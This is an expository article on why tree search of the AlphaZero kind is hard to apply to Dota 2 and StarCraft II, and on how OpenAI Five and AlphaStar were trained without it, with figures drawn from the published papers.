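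The remaining condition, correct Q values, is never fully met when a neural network estimates them. *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (2023) points out that one overestimated position can lower the probability of a good move. This may help explain why KataGo kept misjudging ring-shaped groups. If the network overrates a ring, the searches it guides will usually produce targets that overrate it too.

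Oren and colleagues tried to limit the damage from such errors. Standard Gumbel AlphaZero uses one η for all moves in a position, but they gave each move its own η, larger for moves with few visits, so that a poorly tested value changes the target less. On 9×9 Go, this added 107.8 Elo points on average over five training runs. The lead grew to 277 points when they also gave the network an output that predicts Q for each move. The same output made the standard version weaker, presumably because that version gave poor predictions as much weight as good ones.

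### Trading search in play for training

A program can use computing power to train longer or to search more in each game. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far one can replace the other in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, always with a search of 64 nodes. He then had some of the 9×9 models play with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

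For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player could keep the same strength with about one fifteenth of the search compute during play. A player that needed 64 nodes per move would then need about 4. The tree can't shrink below one node, at which point the network is effectively playing without search.

Jones had expected search during play to take much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network over all the positions that may come up.

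The rate compares proportions, so the absolute amounts of computation can be very different. Training ten times as much adds the computation of nine more training runs, in return for saving most of the search on each move. If the Hex rate applied to AlphaZero's 3 billion training searches, the extra training would save as much computation as it used only after about 30 billion moves of play. Jones's result also does not show that a program can do without search, because even the networks that played well alone had learned from a 64-node search.

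Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, studied network size in two smaller games, Connect Four and Pentago. They leave open whether their results apply to Go. If the results do apply, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have become stronger for the same training compute with networks up to 100 times larger. But a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, so the search can run fewer simulations when time per move is limited.

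Hamrick and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the uses of search in MuZero, the version of AlphaZero that learns its model. Across tasks that included 9×9 Go, search helped more during training, by computing targets and generating games to learn from, than in choosing moves afterward. The benefit in play varies with the program and the game, however, and for the full-size AlphaGo Zero it was more than 2,000 Elo points.

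### Other ways to train with search

Training a network to imitate the search may not be the best way to prepare it to guide the search. In *AlphaZeroES*, Martin and Sandholm (2024) kept the Gumbel search and the network design but replaced AlphaZero's loss with a method that maximizes the score directly. It makes small random changes to the network's weights, plays with the search switched on, and moves the weights in the directions that raised the score. This method scored higher than AlphaZero's training on several single-player problems, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In a navigation task, it did so without noticeably reducing the errors that AlphaZero's loss measures.

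The networks in these experiments had layers of only 16 units, and the searches used eight simulations. Training by random changes to the weights becomes much less efficient as networks grow, and Martin and Sandholm did not test two-player games, so the result provides little evidence about Go.

Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTS-TTPO*, used a tree to collect better experience for policy-gradient training. After a game, their program picks a state where its current policy would probably have done better than the recorded moves, and plays on from there. It gives the branches less weight in training so that states with many continuations do not count too heavily. After training, the program played without search and beat PPO, the standard policy-gradient method that OpenAI Five also used, on 34 of 57 Atari games, lost on 22 and tied on one. Like MCTS, the method needs a simulator that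 can return to a chosen earlier state.

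## What prevents the same search in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

A program can apply the rules of Go almost instantly from any position, and the players take turns, see the whole board and have time to think. Dota 2 lacks most of these advantages. StarCraft II, in which each player builds bases and commands an army, raises many of the same problems. Berner and colleagues note that it shares Dota 2's real-time play, hidden information and long games.

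OpenAI published enough about Dota 2 to estimate how much computation a search would have needed. OpenAI (2018) gave some figures when it announced OpenAI Five, and Berner and colleagues later gave others for the agent that beat the world champions.

| | Go | Dota 2, 2018 post | Dota 2, Berner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to compute one tick of the game | Nanoseconds | Milliseconds | Not given |
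| Actions to choose from at each step | About 250 | About 1,000 valid, out of 170,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| Steps per game | About 150 | About 20,000 | About 20,000 |
| Agent's average reaction time | Not relevant | 80 ms | 217 ms |

A tick, or frame, is the game's smallest unit of time. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so one of its steps lasted 0.133 seconds. The two counts of actions differ mainly because the 2018 figure of 1,000 leaves out continuous choices, such as where to aim.

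### Engine speed

The Dota 2 engine is slow because the game's rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code. OpenAI says each frame takes "milliseconds" to compute. At the low end, 1 millisecond per frame, simulating 30 seconds of play (900 frames) would take 0.9 seconds. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training. Simulating 800 lines of Dota 2 play, each 30 seconds long, would take 12 minutes, about 5,400 times the 0.133 seconds available for each action.

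At this engine speed, no number of computers could look 30 seconds ahead before the next action was due, because each frame depends on the one before. With 800 computers, each could follow one line, but every line would still take 0.9 seconds. In the 0.133 seconds available, a computer can simulate only 133 frames, or about 4.4 seconds of play.

A tree search could use far fewer frames, because each of AlphaZero's simulations adds only one position to the tree. If a Dota 2 program saved a copy of the game at every position in its tree, each simulation would need only one new step of four frames. The engine would then take 3.2 seconds to run 800 simulations, which is still 24 times the time available.

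The program also has to choose an action for every hero at each simulated step, which takes ten network evaluations with five heroes on each side. A 30-second line has 225 steps and needs 2,250 evaluations, so 800 such lines need 1.8 million, compared with at most 800 evaluations for 800 simulations in Go.

### Returning to an earlier state

A search must also be able to return to an earlier state. OpenAI controlled the game through a helper program attached to the running engine. Berner and colleagues mention no command for restoring a saved match, but they do not rule out that the engine could have restored one.

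Without saved states, a program could start a new game and repeat every action up to the present, as long as the engine's random events also came out the same way. Twenty minutes into a match, this would mean replaying 36,000 frames. At 1 millisecond per frame, the program would take 36 seconds to return to the present each time it tried another action.

A saved match would also include the positions of enemies in the fog of war, so an agent that searched from it would be cheating. OpenAI's agents read the game through Valve's scripting interface, which withholds whatever is in the fog. An agent limited to that interface would have to guess the hidden part of the state before it could start a simulation.

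Search is practical in games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, because the engine is fast and a program can restore its state. Researchers run these games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The console had only 128 bytes of memory, so copying a game's state takes little computation. *Width-based Lookaheads with Learnt Base Policies and Heuristics Over the Atari-2600 Benchmark* (O'Toole, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that set the emulator to the current state, try out sequences of actions and add up the rewards. The agents can search without a description of the rules, treating the emulator as a black box.

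Many of these agents use *width-based planning*, which drops any line of play that stops producing something new. The simplest version, IW(1), keeps a state only if it is the first in the search to have some feature, such as a certain pixel being a certain shade of gray. If a character steps left and then right, the screen may look as it did before, in which case the search abandons that line. O'Toole and colleagues shrink the screen to 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades, which gives about 1.8 million possible features. Each state kept must be the first to have at least one of these features, so the search can keep at most about 1.8 million states, however many sequences of actions exist.

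O'Toole and colleagues review work in which IW(1), without any training, beat both breadth-first search and UCT, a standard form of MCTS, on Atari games. A later version that explores one line deeply before trying the next did much better than IW(1) when decisions were made in close to real time. O'Toole and colleagues added a policy network to choose which actions to try and a value network to estimate the value of the states where lines end, and trained both on the moves that the search chose. Their best program outperformed three earlier width-based planners that also used neural networks.

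Search works in Atari games, which have moving objects, frequent decisions and pixel images as input, so none of these features rules it out. But an Atari player chooses from at most 18 actions, and in most of the games no opponent has hidden information.

### Acting while the game continues

A live Dota 2 match continues while an agent searches, so its hero may die before the search finishes, and the result will apply to a situation that has passed. OpenAI Five had a smaller delay even without search. The game advanced four frames while its network processed each observation, so the agent took between 167 and 267 milliseconds to react to something new.

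The time limit was less strict in training, because OpenAI's interface could pause the game until an action arrived. OpenAI could therefore have let a slow search finish before each action, but each game would have taken far longer, and OpenAI's training method relied on playing an enormous number of games.

Muppidi and colleagues, who also studied Go with a clock, found a way to search while a game continues. In their versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the agent chooses how many frames, from one to four, to spend on a decision. If it chooses four, its policy network picks actions directly for the first three frames, taking about 2 milliseconds per action, while MCTS runs in the background. On the fourth frame, the agent takes the action the search recommends.

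The search also allows for its own delay. It simulates the three actions the agent will take while the search runs, then looks for the best action in the resulting state. Muppidi and colleagues note that this requires a perfect simulator. If the simulator put a ghost in the wrong place after three frames, the search would choose an action for the wrong state.

As in the Go experiments, a small network chose how long to search. The table compares its scores with those of the best agent that searched for a fixed number of frames.

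| Game | Best fixed search time | Learned search time |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 | 16.54 |

In Pac-Man, the agent tended to react at once when a ghost was close and to search longest when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it reacted at once on a nearly empty board, where almost any placement works, and searched longer when the board was crowded.

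The researchers also ran the game on one graphics processor and the search on another, so that the game actually continued during the search. At nine frames per second, the scores stayed close to those from simulation.

A frame at that speed lasts 111 milliseconds, a little less than the 133 milliseconds between OpenAI Five's actions. An H100, a powerful graphics processor, could run about 32 simulations per frame. In Dota 2, again at 1 millisecond per frame, the engine alone would take 128 milliseconds to run 32 simulations of one four-frame step each. That would leave almost no time for the network evaluations before the next action.

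Agents built on language models have a similar problem when they reason in text before acting. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) measures time in tokens, the pieces of words that a model generates. As the token limit per step decreased, the score of an agent that planned before acting fell from 0.92 to 0.05. The score of AgileThinker, which combines planning with quick reactions, fell only from 0.90 to 0.58.

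Training under time pressure helps more. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), two methods that trained agents while the environment kept moving earned on average 83% and 61% of the reward on unfamiliar tasks. AgileThinker and an agent that always finished reasoning before acting averaged 18% each. Both relied on a model trained in environments that pause while the agent reasons. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) uses Tetris to show that the right amount of thinking can change within seconds. A model can compare placements while a piece is high above the stack, but it has to stop in time to move the piece into position. All these agents reason in words and do not search with an exact forward model, so the results are evidence about the effects of delay, not about tree search.

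### Large numbers of actions and long games

A search of 800 simulations cannot try each of 8,000 available actions even once. But that count exaggerates how many different choices a player has. In the two games against the world champions, a hero had on average 8.1 basic actions available, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell. The thousands come from the details of each action, for which OpenAI Five could choose among 4 delays, 189 units and 81 positions around a unit. A spell that needs all three, such as the one the hero Sniper uses to rain shrapnel on an area, contributes up to 4 × 189 × 81 = 61,236 actions.

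Many of the possible actions are nearly the same. Aiming slightly further left often makes no difference, and OpenAI Five never learned to use the option to delay an action. A search could therefore draw a few candidates from the policy network and ignore the rest, as Gumbel AlphaZero already does in Go.

The number grows much faster when a search considers the whole team. If each of five heroes has 8,000 actions, the team has about 3 × 10¹⁹ combinations at every step. OpenAI Five did not have to compare them, because a separate copy of the network chose each hero's action. A search could similarly try actions for one hero while the policy network controlled the other four, but it might miss plans that require several heroes to change their actions together. The problem is worse in StarCraft II because a player controls many units.

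Long games have a similar effect, even for a search that stops early and uses a value network. Twenty moves cover about 13% of a typical Go game, while twenty of OpenAI Five's steps cover 2.7 seconds of a 45-minute match. Searching that far ahead may reveal that going for a last hit will get a hero killed, but not whether giving up part of the map will help later.

Berner and colleagues measured how much distant consequences matter. They define an agent's horizon as H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the length of a step in seconds and γ is the discount on future rewards. A γ of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes. They continued training an agent that had this horizon, but with longer ones. Its win rate against its earlier self kept rising up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller.

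Six minutes of Dota 2 is 2,700 steps, far more than AlphaZero searches ahead in Go. A Dota 2 search would have to rely on its value network for almost all long-term strategy, or plan in larger units that take many steps to carry out, such as "go to the enemy's tower".

### Hidden information and simultaneous moves

An agent that cannot see the whole state might guess the hidden part many times, search from each guess as if it were true, and average the results. This goes wrong because the agent can plan differently for each guess, although in the real game it will not know which guess is right.

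Suppose the weakened hero from the earlier example thinks there is a 50% chance that an enemy is in the woods and will strike. Attacking the creep is worth 0.4 if nobody is there and −0.6 if the enemy is, or −0.1 on average. Stepping back is worth 0. The hero can also wait for a moment, but it loses nothing and learns nothing about the woods by doing so.

In the search, waiting and then attacking is worth 0.4 if the woods are assumed to be empty, and waiting and then stepping back is worth 0 if an enemy is assumed to be there. These values average 0.2, so waiting looks like the best choice. But waiting doesn't reveal whether an enemy is there, so the hero's best option afterwards will still be to step back, for 0. At the next step, the same search would choose waiting again.

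A second difficulty is that opponents draw conclusions from what a player does. Suppose a poker player bets 1 into a pot of 1. The opponent can fold or call. Calling wins 2 if the bet was a bluff and loses 1 if it was not, so it breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent should fold, and the player's strong hands earn less. If the player bluffs more often, the opponent should always call. The value of betting with a weak hand therefore depends on how the player would have played a strong one. In Go, the value of a position does not depend on what either player would have done in a different position.

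Poker programs solve both problems by searching over beliefs. For each player, the program keeps a probability for every hand the player might hold, given the actions so far. It then works out a strategy for all of these hands together, including how often to bluff with each. In Texas hold'em a player has one of 1,326 possible two-card hands, so the list of probabilities is short enough to handle. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, and the later programs ReBeL and Student of Games all search this way. Poker's rules give these programs an exact and fast forward model, but the programs still need a different kind of search from AlphaZero's.

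The list becomes far too long in Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see. One player's pieces can start in about 10³³ arrangements. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates the number of possible game states at 10⁵³⁵.

DeepMind's DeepNash, the first program to play Stratego at the level of top human players, did not search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how it learned through self-play and chose its moves directly from a network. It reached third place on Gravon, an online Stratego platform. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, wrote that he had never before seen a program come close to the level needed to beat an experienced human.

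Search has since improved play in at least one version of Stratego. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that played human experts at Barrage Stratego, a shorter variant with eight pieces on each side. It first played without search because its belief model was still in training. The researchers then added search and arranged a 50-game series against the player who had lost to the network by the smallest margin. Ataraxos won 31 games, lost 14 and drew 5, even though its opponent had already played against the network, which set up its pieces in the same way and had a similar style. The series involved only one opponent and one small variant, but it shows that search can help even a strong network.

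In Dota 2, the hidden information includes the positions of enemy heroes, which change constantly. On a coarse 100-by-100 grid of the map, five hidden heroes could occupy 10²⁰ combinations of squares. An agent can rule out many of these because it knows where it last saw each hero and how fast heroes move. But a belief search would have to update the rest several times per second and also consider what the enemy knows about the agent's team.

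Players in Dota 2 also act at the same time. Suppose an enemy fires a projectile to the left or right just as the hero dodges to the left or right, and the hero scores −1 if hit and 0 if not. A search that assumes the players take turns values this position at −1 if the enemy moves second, because every dodge fails, or at 0 if the hero moves second, because the hero always escapes. The hero's best strategy is to dodge left or right with equal probability, which scores −0.5 on average. To find this strategy, a search has to compute probabilities for both players' actions together, whereas a search in Go can look for a single best move.

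Short steps do not remove the problem, because people take about 250 milliseconds to react to what they see, which is nearly two of OpenAI Five's steps. During that time, a human player is still acting without having responded to the agent's latest action.

### The search in OpenAI's hero draft

OpenAI did use search in one part of Dota 2, the draft, in which the teams take turns choosing their heroes before a match. The draft strongly influences the strategies available later. OpenAI Five supported 17 heroes. One team could choose five of them in 6,188 ways, and the other could then choose five of the remaining twelve in 792 ways, for a total of 4,900,896 possible line-ups.

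OpenAI evaluated the line-ups with an extra output of its network, trained to predict the winner while a game is in progress. Almost nothing has happened in the first few frames of a match, so the prediction at that point depends mainly on the heroes. OpenAI had trained its agents with randomly chosen heroes, which gave the network experience with a wide range of combinations. It computed the prediction for every line-up in advance and stored the results.

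The drafting program then worked backward from complete line-ups, using minimax. When OpenAI Five has the last pick, eight heroes remain, and the program takes the one that gives the highest predicted chance of winning. That chance becomes the value of the draft before the last pick. If the humans have the pick before that, the program assumes they will take the hero that leaves OpenAI Five with the lowest value. Repeating this calculation for every earlier pick gives the best choice at each one against an opponent who also picks perfectly.

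Teams can reach the same line-up by picking its heroes in different orders. The program uses dynamic programming, which stores the value of each partial line-up and reuses it whenever another sequence of picks leads there. It therefore needs fewer than five million predictions to cover about 70.6 billion sequences of ten picks.

In the first game against the world champions, the program initially estimated OpenAI Five's chance of winning at 52.8%. The humans' first pick, a mistake by the program's evaluation, raised the estimate to 65.1%. Their second and third picks raised it further, and their last two left it unchanged because they were the ones the program would have chosen. OpenAI Five won the game.

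OpenAI had used a similar method in August 2018, in a match against a team made up largely of commentators. In *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, a forum discussion of the match, gwern describes the method as simple tree search with the value function. OpenAI Five won the two games with a normal draft and lost the third, where the audience did the drafting. Three games are too few to show how much the draft mattered.

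The draft has the properties that make search practical in Go. Its rules are simple and exact, both teams see every pick, and they choose in turn from at most 17 options. As in Go, the weak point is the search's reliance on a learned evaluation. For example, the network gave the hero Earthshaker a low value because OpenAI's agents had trouble with the geometry of one of the hero's spells. Human players value Earthshaker more highly, so the program may have underestimated human teams that chose it.

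### What would remain with a perfect engine

Suppose OpenAI had had an exact copy of the Dota 2 engine that took 100 nanoseconds per frame and could start from any state. The copy could simulate 800 lines of play, each 30 seconds long, in 0.072 seconds, which is within the 0.133 seconds available. The 1.8 million network evaluations would still take far too long, but a tree search that added one step per simulation would need only about 8,000, or about 60,000 per second. AlphaZero searched faster than that in chess, although with a different network and special hardware. A shallow search would therefore be plausible even in real time.

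A better engine would remove two problems with the forward model, its slow speed and the lack of saved states. It would also make the time limit on decisions much easier to meet. The large number of actions and the length of the game would still limit the search, but good policy and value networks can reduce both problems, as they do in Go. A better engine would not reduce the problems of hidden information and simultaneous moves, because even a perfect engine needs the current state and both sides' actions as input.

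Generals.io, a simpler real-time strategy game, comes close to this imagined case. Two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Fog covers everything except a player's own territory and the squares next to it, and both players move at the same time, every half second. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a simulator that computes 42.8 million turns per second on one graphics processor by running 262,144 games in parallel. In replays of 10,000 ranked games, every square matched the real game on every turn. The simulator computes each turn from the game state, so a program could start it from any state.

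At that speed, the simulator can follow 262,144 lines for 60 turns, or 30 seconds of play, in about 0.37 seconds, which is less than one half-second turn but doesn't include the network evaluations. Yet Straka and colleagues used PPO, as OpenAI had for Dota 2, to train a policy that chooses its moves directly. It ranked first in the weekly rankings ten weeks in a row and beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

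Their result in Generals.io shows that an agent can reach superhuman strength without search in a game with fog and simultaneous moves, even when a fast and exact simulator is available. The gains in Barrage Stratego suggest that search might still have helped.

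## How OpenAI Five and AlphaStar act without search

The Generals.io agent chose its moves directly from a trained network, as OpenAI Five had done in Dota 2 seven years earlier. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, works similarly. These agents do not work out the consequences of an action during the match, so their networks must learn beforehand which actions tend to turn out well.

### One decision by OpenAI Five

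Every fourth frame, the network that controls a hero receives about 16,000 values. Most describe the 189 units it can take into account, including each unit's position and its health over the last 16 steps. For an enemy hero in the fog, the values include the time since it was last visible. The network's first layers compress these values into a single vector.

The vector goes into an LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of network layer that keeps information from one step to the next. OpenAI's LSTM has 4,096 units and holds 84% of the network's 159 million parameters. Each unit stores a number c and updates it at every step:

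c(new) = f · c(old) + i · g

Here g is new information, and f and i are "gates" between 0 and 1. The network computes all three from the current input and the LSTM's previous output. If f is 1 and i is 0, the unit keeps its number. If f stays at 0.999 and nothing new comes in, half of the number is left after 92 seconds.

The network uses the LSTM's output to compute a probability for each basic action available to the hero, such as moving or attacking, as well as probabilities for details such as the target. It then draws one complete action at random according to these probabilities and sends it to the game. Five copies of the network, with the same weights but separate memories, control the five heroes. An extra input identifies the hero each copy controls.

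OpenAI Five never applies an action to a copy of the game to examine the result. The five copies of its network run about 100,000 times in total over a 45-minute match. AlphaZero used up to 800 network evaluations per move in training, so it could reach that total in about 125 moves of Go.

### How a result changes the weights

OpenAI trained the network with PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse. The expectation comes from the value function V, another output of the same network. After each step, the training program computes how far the outcome differed from the expectation:

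δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

Suppose the weakened hero from the earlier example attacks the creep and there is an 80% chance that an enemy in the woods will strike. V is 2.0 before the attack. The hero gets 0.4 for the last hit, but a well-trained V falls to 1.2 because the hero will probably die. With γ close to 1, δ is about 0.4 + 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.4, so the attack counts as a mistake even before the enemy appears.

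The *advantage* of an action also includes the differences at later steps, with decreasing weight:

A = δ₀ + (γλ) · δ₁ + (γλ)² · δ₂ + …

This is generalized advantage estimation, and OpenAI set λ to 0.95. If the enemy kills the hero at the next step, and death again subtracts only 1 point, V returns to 2.0 and δ₁ is −1 + 2.0 − 1.2 = −0.2. The advantage of the attack is then −0.4 + 0.95 · (−0.2) = −0.59. If the enemy holds off, δ₁ is +0.8 and the advantage is +0.36. These values are close to the −0.6 and +0.4 from the two-move search, although PPO gets only one of the two outcomes from each game.

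PPO then changes the weights to increase the average, over a large batch of steps, of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its probability when the agent took it, and "clip" keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If the attack had a probability of 0.30 and an advantage of −0.59, lowering its probability to 0.24 improves the objective, but lowering it further does not. This limit keeps the policy from changing too much in response to a single batch. A separate bonus for varied choices helps prevent the agent from settling too early on one way of playing.

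### Learning about consequences minutes away

In the final version of OpenAI Five, γ was 1 − 1/6300. With steps of T = 0.133 seconds, the horizon is

H = T / (1 − γ) = 0.133 · 6300 ≈ 840 seconds

A reward 14 minutes in the future counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. With the 180-second horizon that OpenAI used earlier, it would count for about 1%.

But the gradients, which determine how each weight should change, pass back through only 16 steps of the LSTM, or about 2.1 seconds. With λ at 0.95, the advantage depends mainly on what happens in the few seconds after the action. Training relies almost entirely on the value function to estimate the action's later effects.

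The value function learns to do this in stages. The machines that played the training games sent their data in pieces of 256 steps, or 34 seconds. A 45-minute match has about 79 pieces, and only the last one contains the win or loss. The value function first learns which situations near the end lead to a win. When it trains on the preceding piece, it uses its own prediction at the end of that piece in place of the rewards still to come. Over many games, information about the final result moves back toward the start of the match, and errors in its predictions can too.

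The LSTM's memory helps because it runs through the whole match, even though training adjusts the LSTM over only 16 steps, or about two seconds, at a time. Suppose an enemy hero walks into the woods. Remembering this improves the value prediction two seconds later, which covers rewards many minutes away, so training favors weights that store the fact. Because the same weights apply at every step, the LSTM can keep the fact long after those two seconds. It is much harder for the LSTM to learn to store a fact that improves no prediction at first and matters only ten minutes later.

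Berner and colleagues take the rising win rates at horizons of 6 to 12 minutes as evidence that training can assign credit over that span. The agent in this test was already skilled when they lengthened its horizon, so its value function was already good when the test began. They did not expect long-horizon planning in agents trained from scratch.

### Rewards, data and the Rerun experiment

OpenAI's intermediate rewards give the agents earlier feedback on their actions. For example, the agents receive a reward when a tower falls, perhaps half an hour before the game ends. To test how much the agents depended on such rewards, Berner and colleagues trained one on wins and losses alone, with a horizon of one hour.

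OpenAI measured the strength of the agent trained only on wins and losses with TrueSkill, a rating system in which a random player has 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. The agent reached 155, compared with about 105 for a hand-written program that can beat beginners but not amateurs, and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions. The agent therefore learned a fair amount of Dota 2 from the final result alone, but it learned much more slowly than with the full set of rewards and played the early part of the game less well. This was a small experiment, so 155 may not be the highest rating an agent can reach this way.

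PPO also needed a constant supply of new games. In small-scale tests, using each piece of data two or three times instead of about once could double the training time. With about eight uses, an agent might never learn to play competently. Training also slowed considerably when the data came from a policy about eight versions old, even though that policy was only a few minutes out of date.

OpenAI Five trained over ten months while OpenAI kept changing the agent and Valve kept updating the game. To avoid restarting training after each change, OpenAI used a set of methods it called "surgery" to transfer the old weights to a new network without making the agent play worse. Afterward, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch using the final agent design and game version.

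| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | 10 months | 2 months |
| Training compute, in PFlops/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Longest horizon | 840 seconds | 360 seconds |

Rerun, an agent OpenAI later trained from scratch using about a fifth of the training compute, won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five. The comparison favors Rerun, because it benefited from what OpenAI had learned in the first ten months. The result also shows that the 14-minute horizon wasn't necessary to beat the original agent.

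The compute figures include only the processors that adjusted the weights, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. Running the games and choosing actions accounted for about 60%. By its 56,000th version, Rerun had trained on roughly 1.7 trillion steps, or about 7,000 years of Dota 2, counting each team's experience separately.

### OpenAI Five's results against people

OpenAI Five lost two games to professional teams at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Those two wins took 38 and 21 minutes.

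Two games are too few to show much about how an agent copes with unusual strategies, so OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days in an event called the Arena. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games. The 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the humans abandoned. Without those games, the win rate is 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five, winning 42 games in total.

OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. In early training, expanding the pool to 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%, but OpenAI never trained an agent with that many heroes to full strength.

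Hand-written scripts chose which items to buy, which abilities to improve and which items to keep in reserve, and controlled the courier, a unit that delivers items. In Berner and colleagues' account, the network decided where heroes went and when they fought. The trained agent forced large group battles when it was well ahead, and avoided fights to gather resources when it was behind. Its weights stayed the same throughout a match but produced different strategies in different situations. This contradicts *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026), which describes the high-level strategy as hard-coded too, with no means of changing it during a game.

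### AlphaStar's training and play

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) call AlphaStar "model free" and say that it avoids the difficulties that imperfect models cause for search. Many earlier programs for the original StarCraft had combined hand-written rules with methods such as search, but none had beaten even a strong casual player.

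At each step, AlphaStar chooses a type of action, the units that will carry it out, a target and the time of its next observation. These choices allow about 10²⁶ combinations. The network makes the choices one at a time, each depending on the earlier ones, so it never has to list the combinations. Like OpenAI Five, it has an LSTM for memory. AlphaStar uses its value functions only in training.

#### Imitating people

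AlphaStar first learned to predict human actions from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. DeepMind then trained it further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. Before any reinforcement learning, the resulting network was better than about 84% of ranked players.

Human games helped with exploration. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft but uses them badly, it will lose more often, so training will make it less likely to build them. It would need to take thousands of well-chosen steps before aircraft helped it win, and it is very unlikely to find those steps by chance.

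To keep AlphaStar using human strategies, DeepMind penalized the policy for moving too far from the one it had learned by imitation. In some training games, DeepMind also rewarded the agents for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which the player built the first 20 buildings and units. The main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for results far in the future.

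In a simplified test on one map, an agent trained without human data had an Elo rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's "Very Easy" built-in opponent. The version that made full use of human data reached 1,540.

#### The league

In ordinary self-play, if strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, an agent can keep switching among the three without becoming stronger overall. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar as a league of agents and regularly added frozen copies of them as opponents.

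The league had three main agents, one for each of StarCraft's races, which have different units and buildings. They played 35% of their games by self-play and most of the others against past members of the league, facing harder opponents more often. In the simplest version of the formula for choosing opponents, one that an agent beats half the time appears five times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

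DeepMind trained three more agents, the "main exploiters", to beat the current main agents. They were meant to expose weaknesses for the main agents to fix, so they did not need to be good all-round players. Six "league exploiters" trained to find strategies that no agent in the league could beat. DeepMind regularly reset the main exploiters, and sometimes the league exploiters, to the imitation-trained network so that they would find new strategies.

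AlphaStar trained for 44 days. Each agent's learning machine processed about 50,000 steps per second and used each step twice. Steps were 0.37 seconds apart on average, so each agent trained on roughly 1,100 years of play.

#### A value function that saw both sides

During training, AlphaStar's value function also received the opponent's observations, which made the training signal less noisy. Suppose an attack fails because the enemy had a large army in the fog. A value function that receives information about that army already predicts a poor result, so training does not attribute the failure entirely to how the agent carried out the attack. In a test against fixed opponents, an agent trained this way won 82% of its games, compared with 22% for one whose value function received only its own side's observations.

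The policy never received this information, so AlphaStar could not see through the fog in a match. OpenAI Five's training did not use the technique, though Berner and colleagues call it a promising direction for Dota 2.

#### Results on the public ladder

According to *Learning to Play*, an early version of AlphaStar beat two top players in December 2018, on one map and with a different interface. In 2019, DeepMind entered a new version anonymously on Battle.net, the official online game service. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and placed above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

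AlphaStar saw the map through a camera view similar to a human player's and could take at most 22 different actions in five seconds. Google DeepMind (2019) says that it played on the same maps and under the same conditions as people, but it used only four of the seven maps then in play. The final version played 30 games with each race against opponents who did not know who they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that that version's rating does not show how AlphaStar would do against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

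### The human knowledge each system used

Without search to guide their training, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar got some of that guidance from people.

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | Only to vary the items bought in training | 971,000 games to imitate |
| Reward | Winning, plus about 20 other events chosen by the team | Winning, plus following human strategies |
| Help with exploration | Random changes to heroes, items and the starting situation | Human strategies and a penalty for departing from human play |
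| Training opponents | Current and earlier copies of itself | A league with specialized exploiters |
| Scripted decisions | Items, abilities and the courier | None |

OpenAI used random changes to teach its agents to fight Roshan, a powerful monster that heroes can kill for a reward. Early agents were too weak to beat Roshan and learned to stay away, so they no longer tried by the time they were strong enough. OpenAI therefore randomized Roshan's health in each training game, sometimes setting it very low, so that even weak agents occasionally won and learned that the fight could bring a reward.

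Both systems got this help in training. It made good actions easier to discover or recognize, and the networks then had to learn when to use them.

### Stronger agents since 2025

No agent published since the start of 2025 appears to be stronger than OpenAI Five at Dota 2 or AlphaStar at StarCraft II. Recent StarCraft II research often uses language models and tests them against the game's built-in opponents. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) tests its agent mainly at difficulty levels 5 and 6, and *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) also compares language-model agents with one another.

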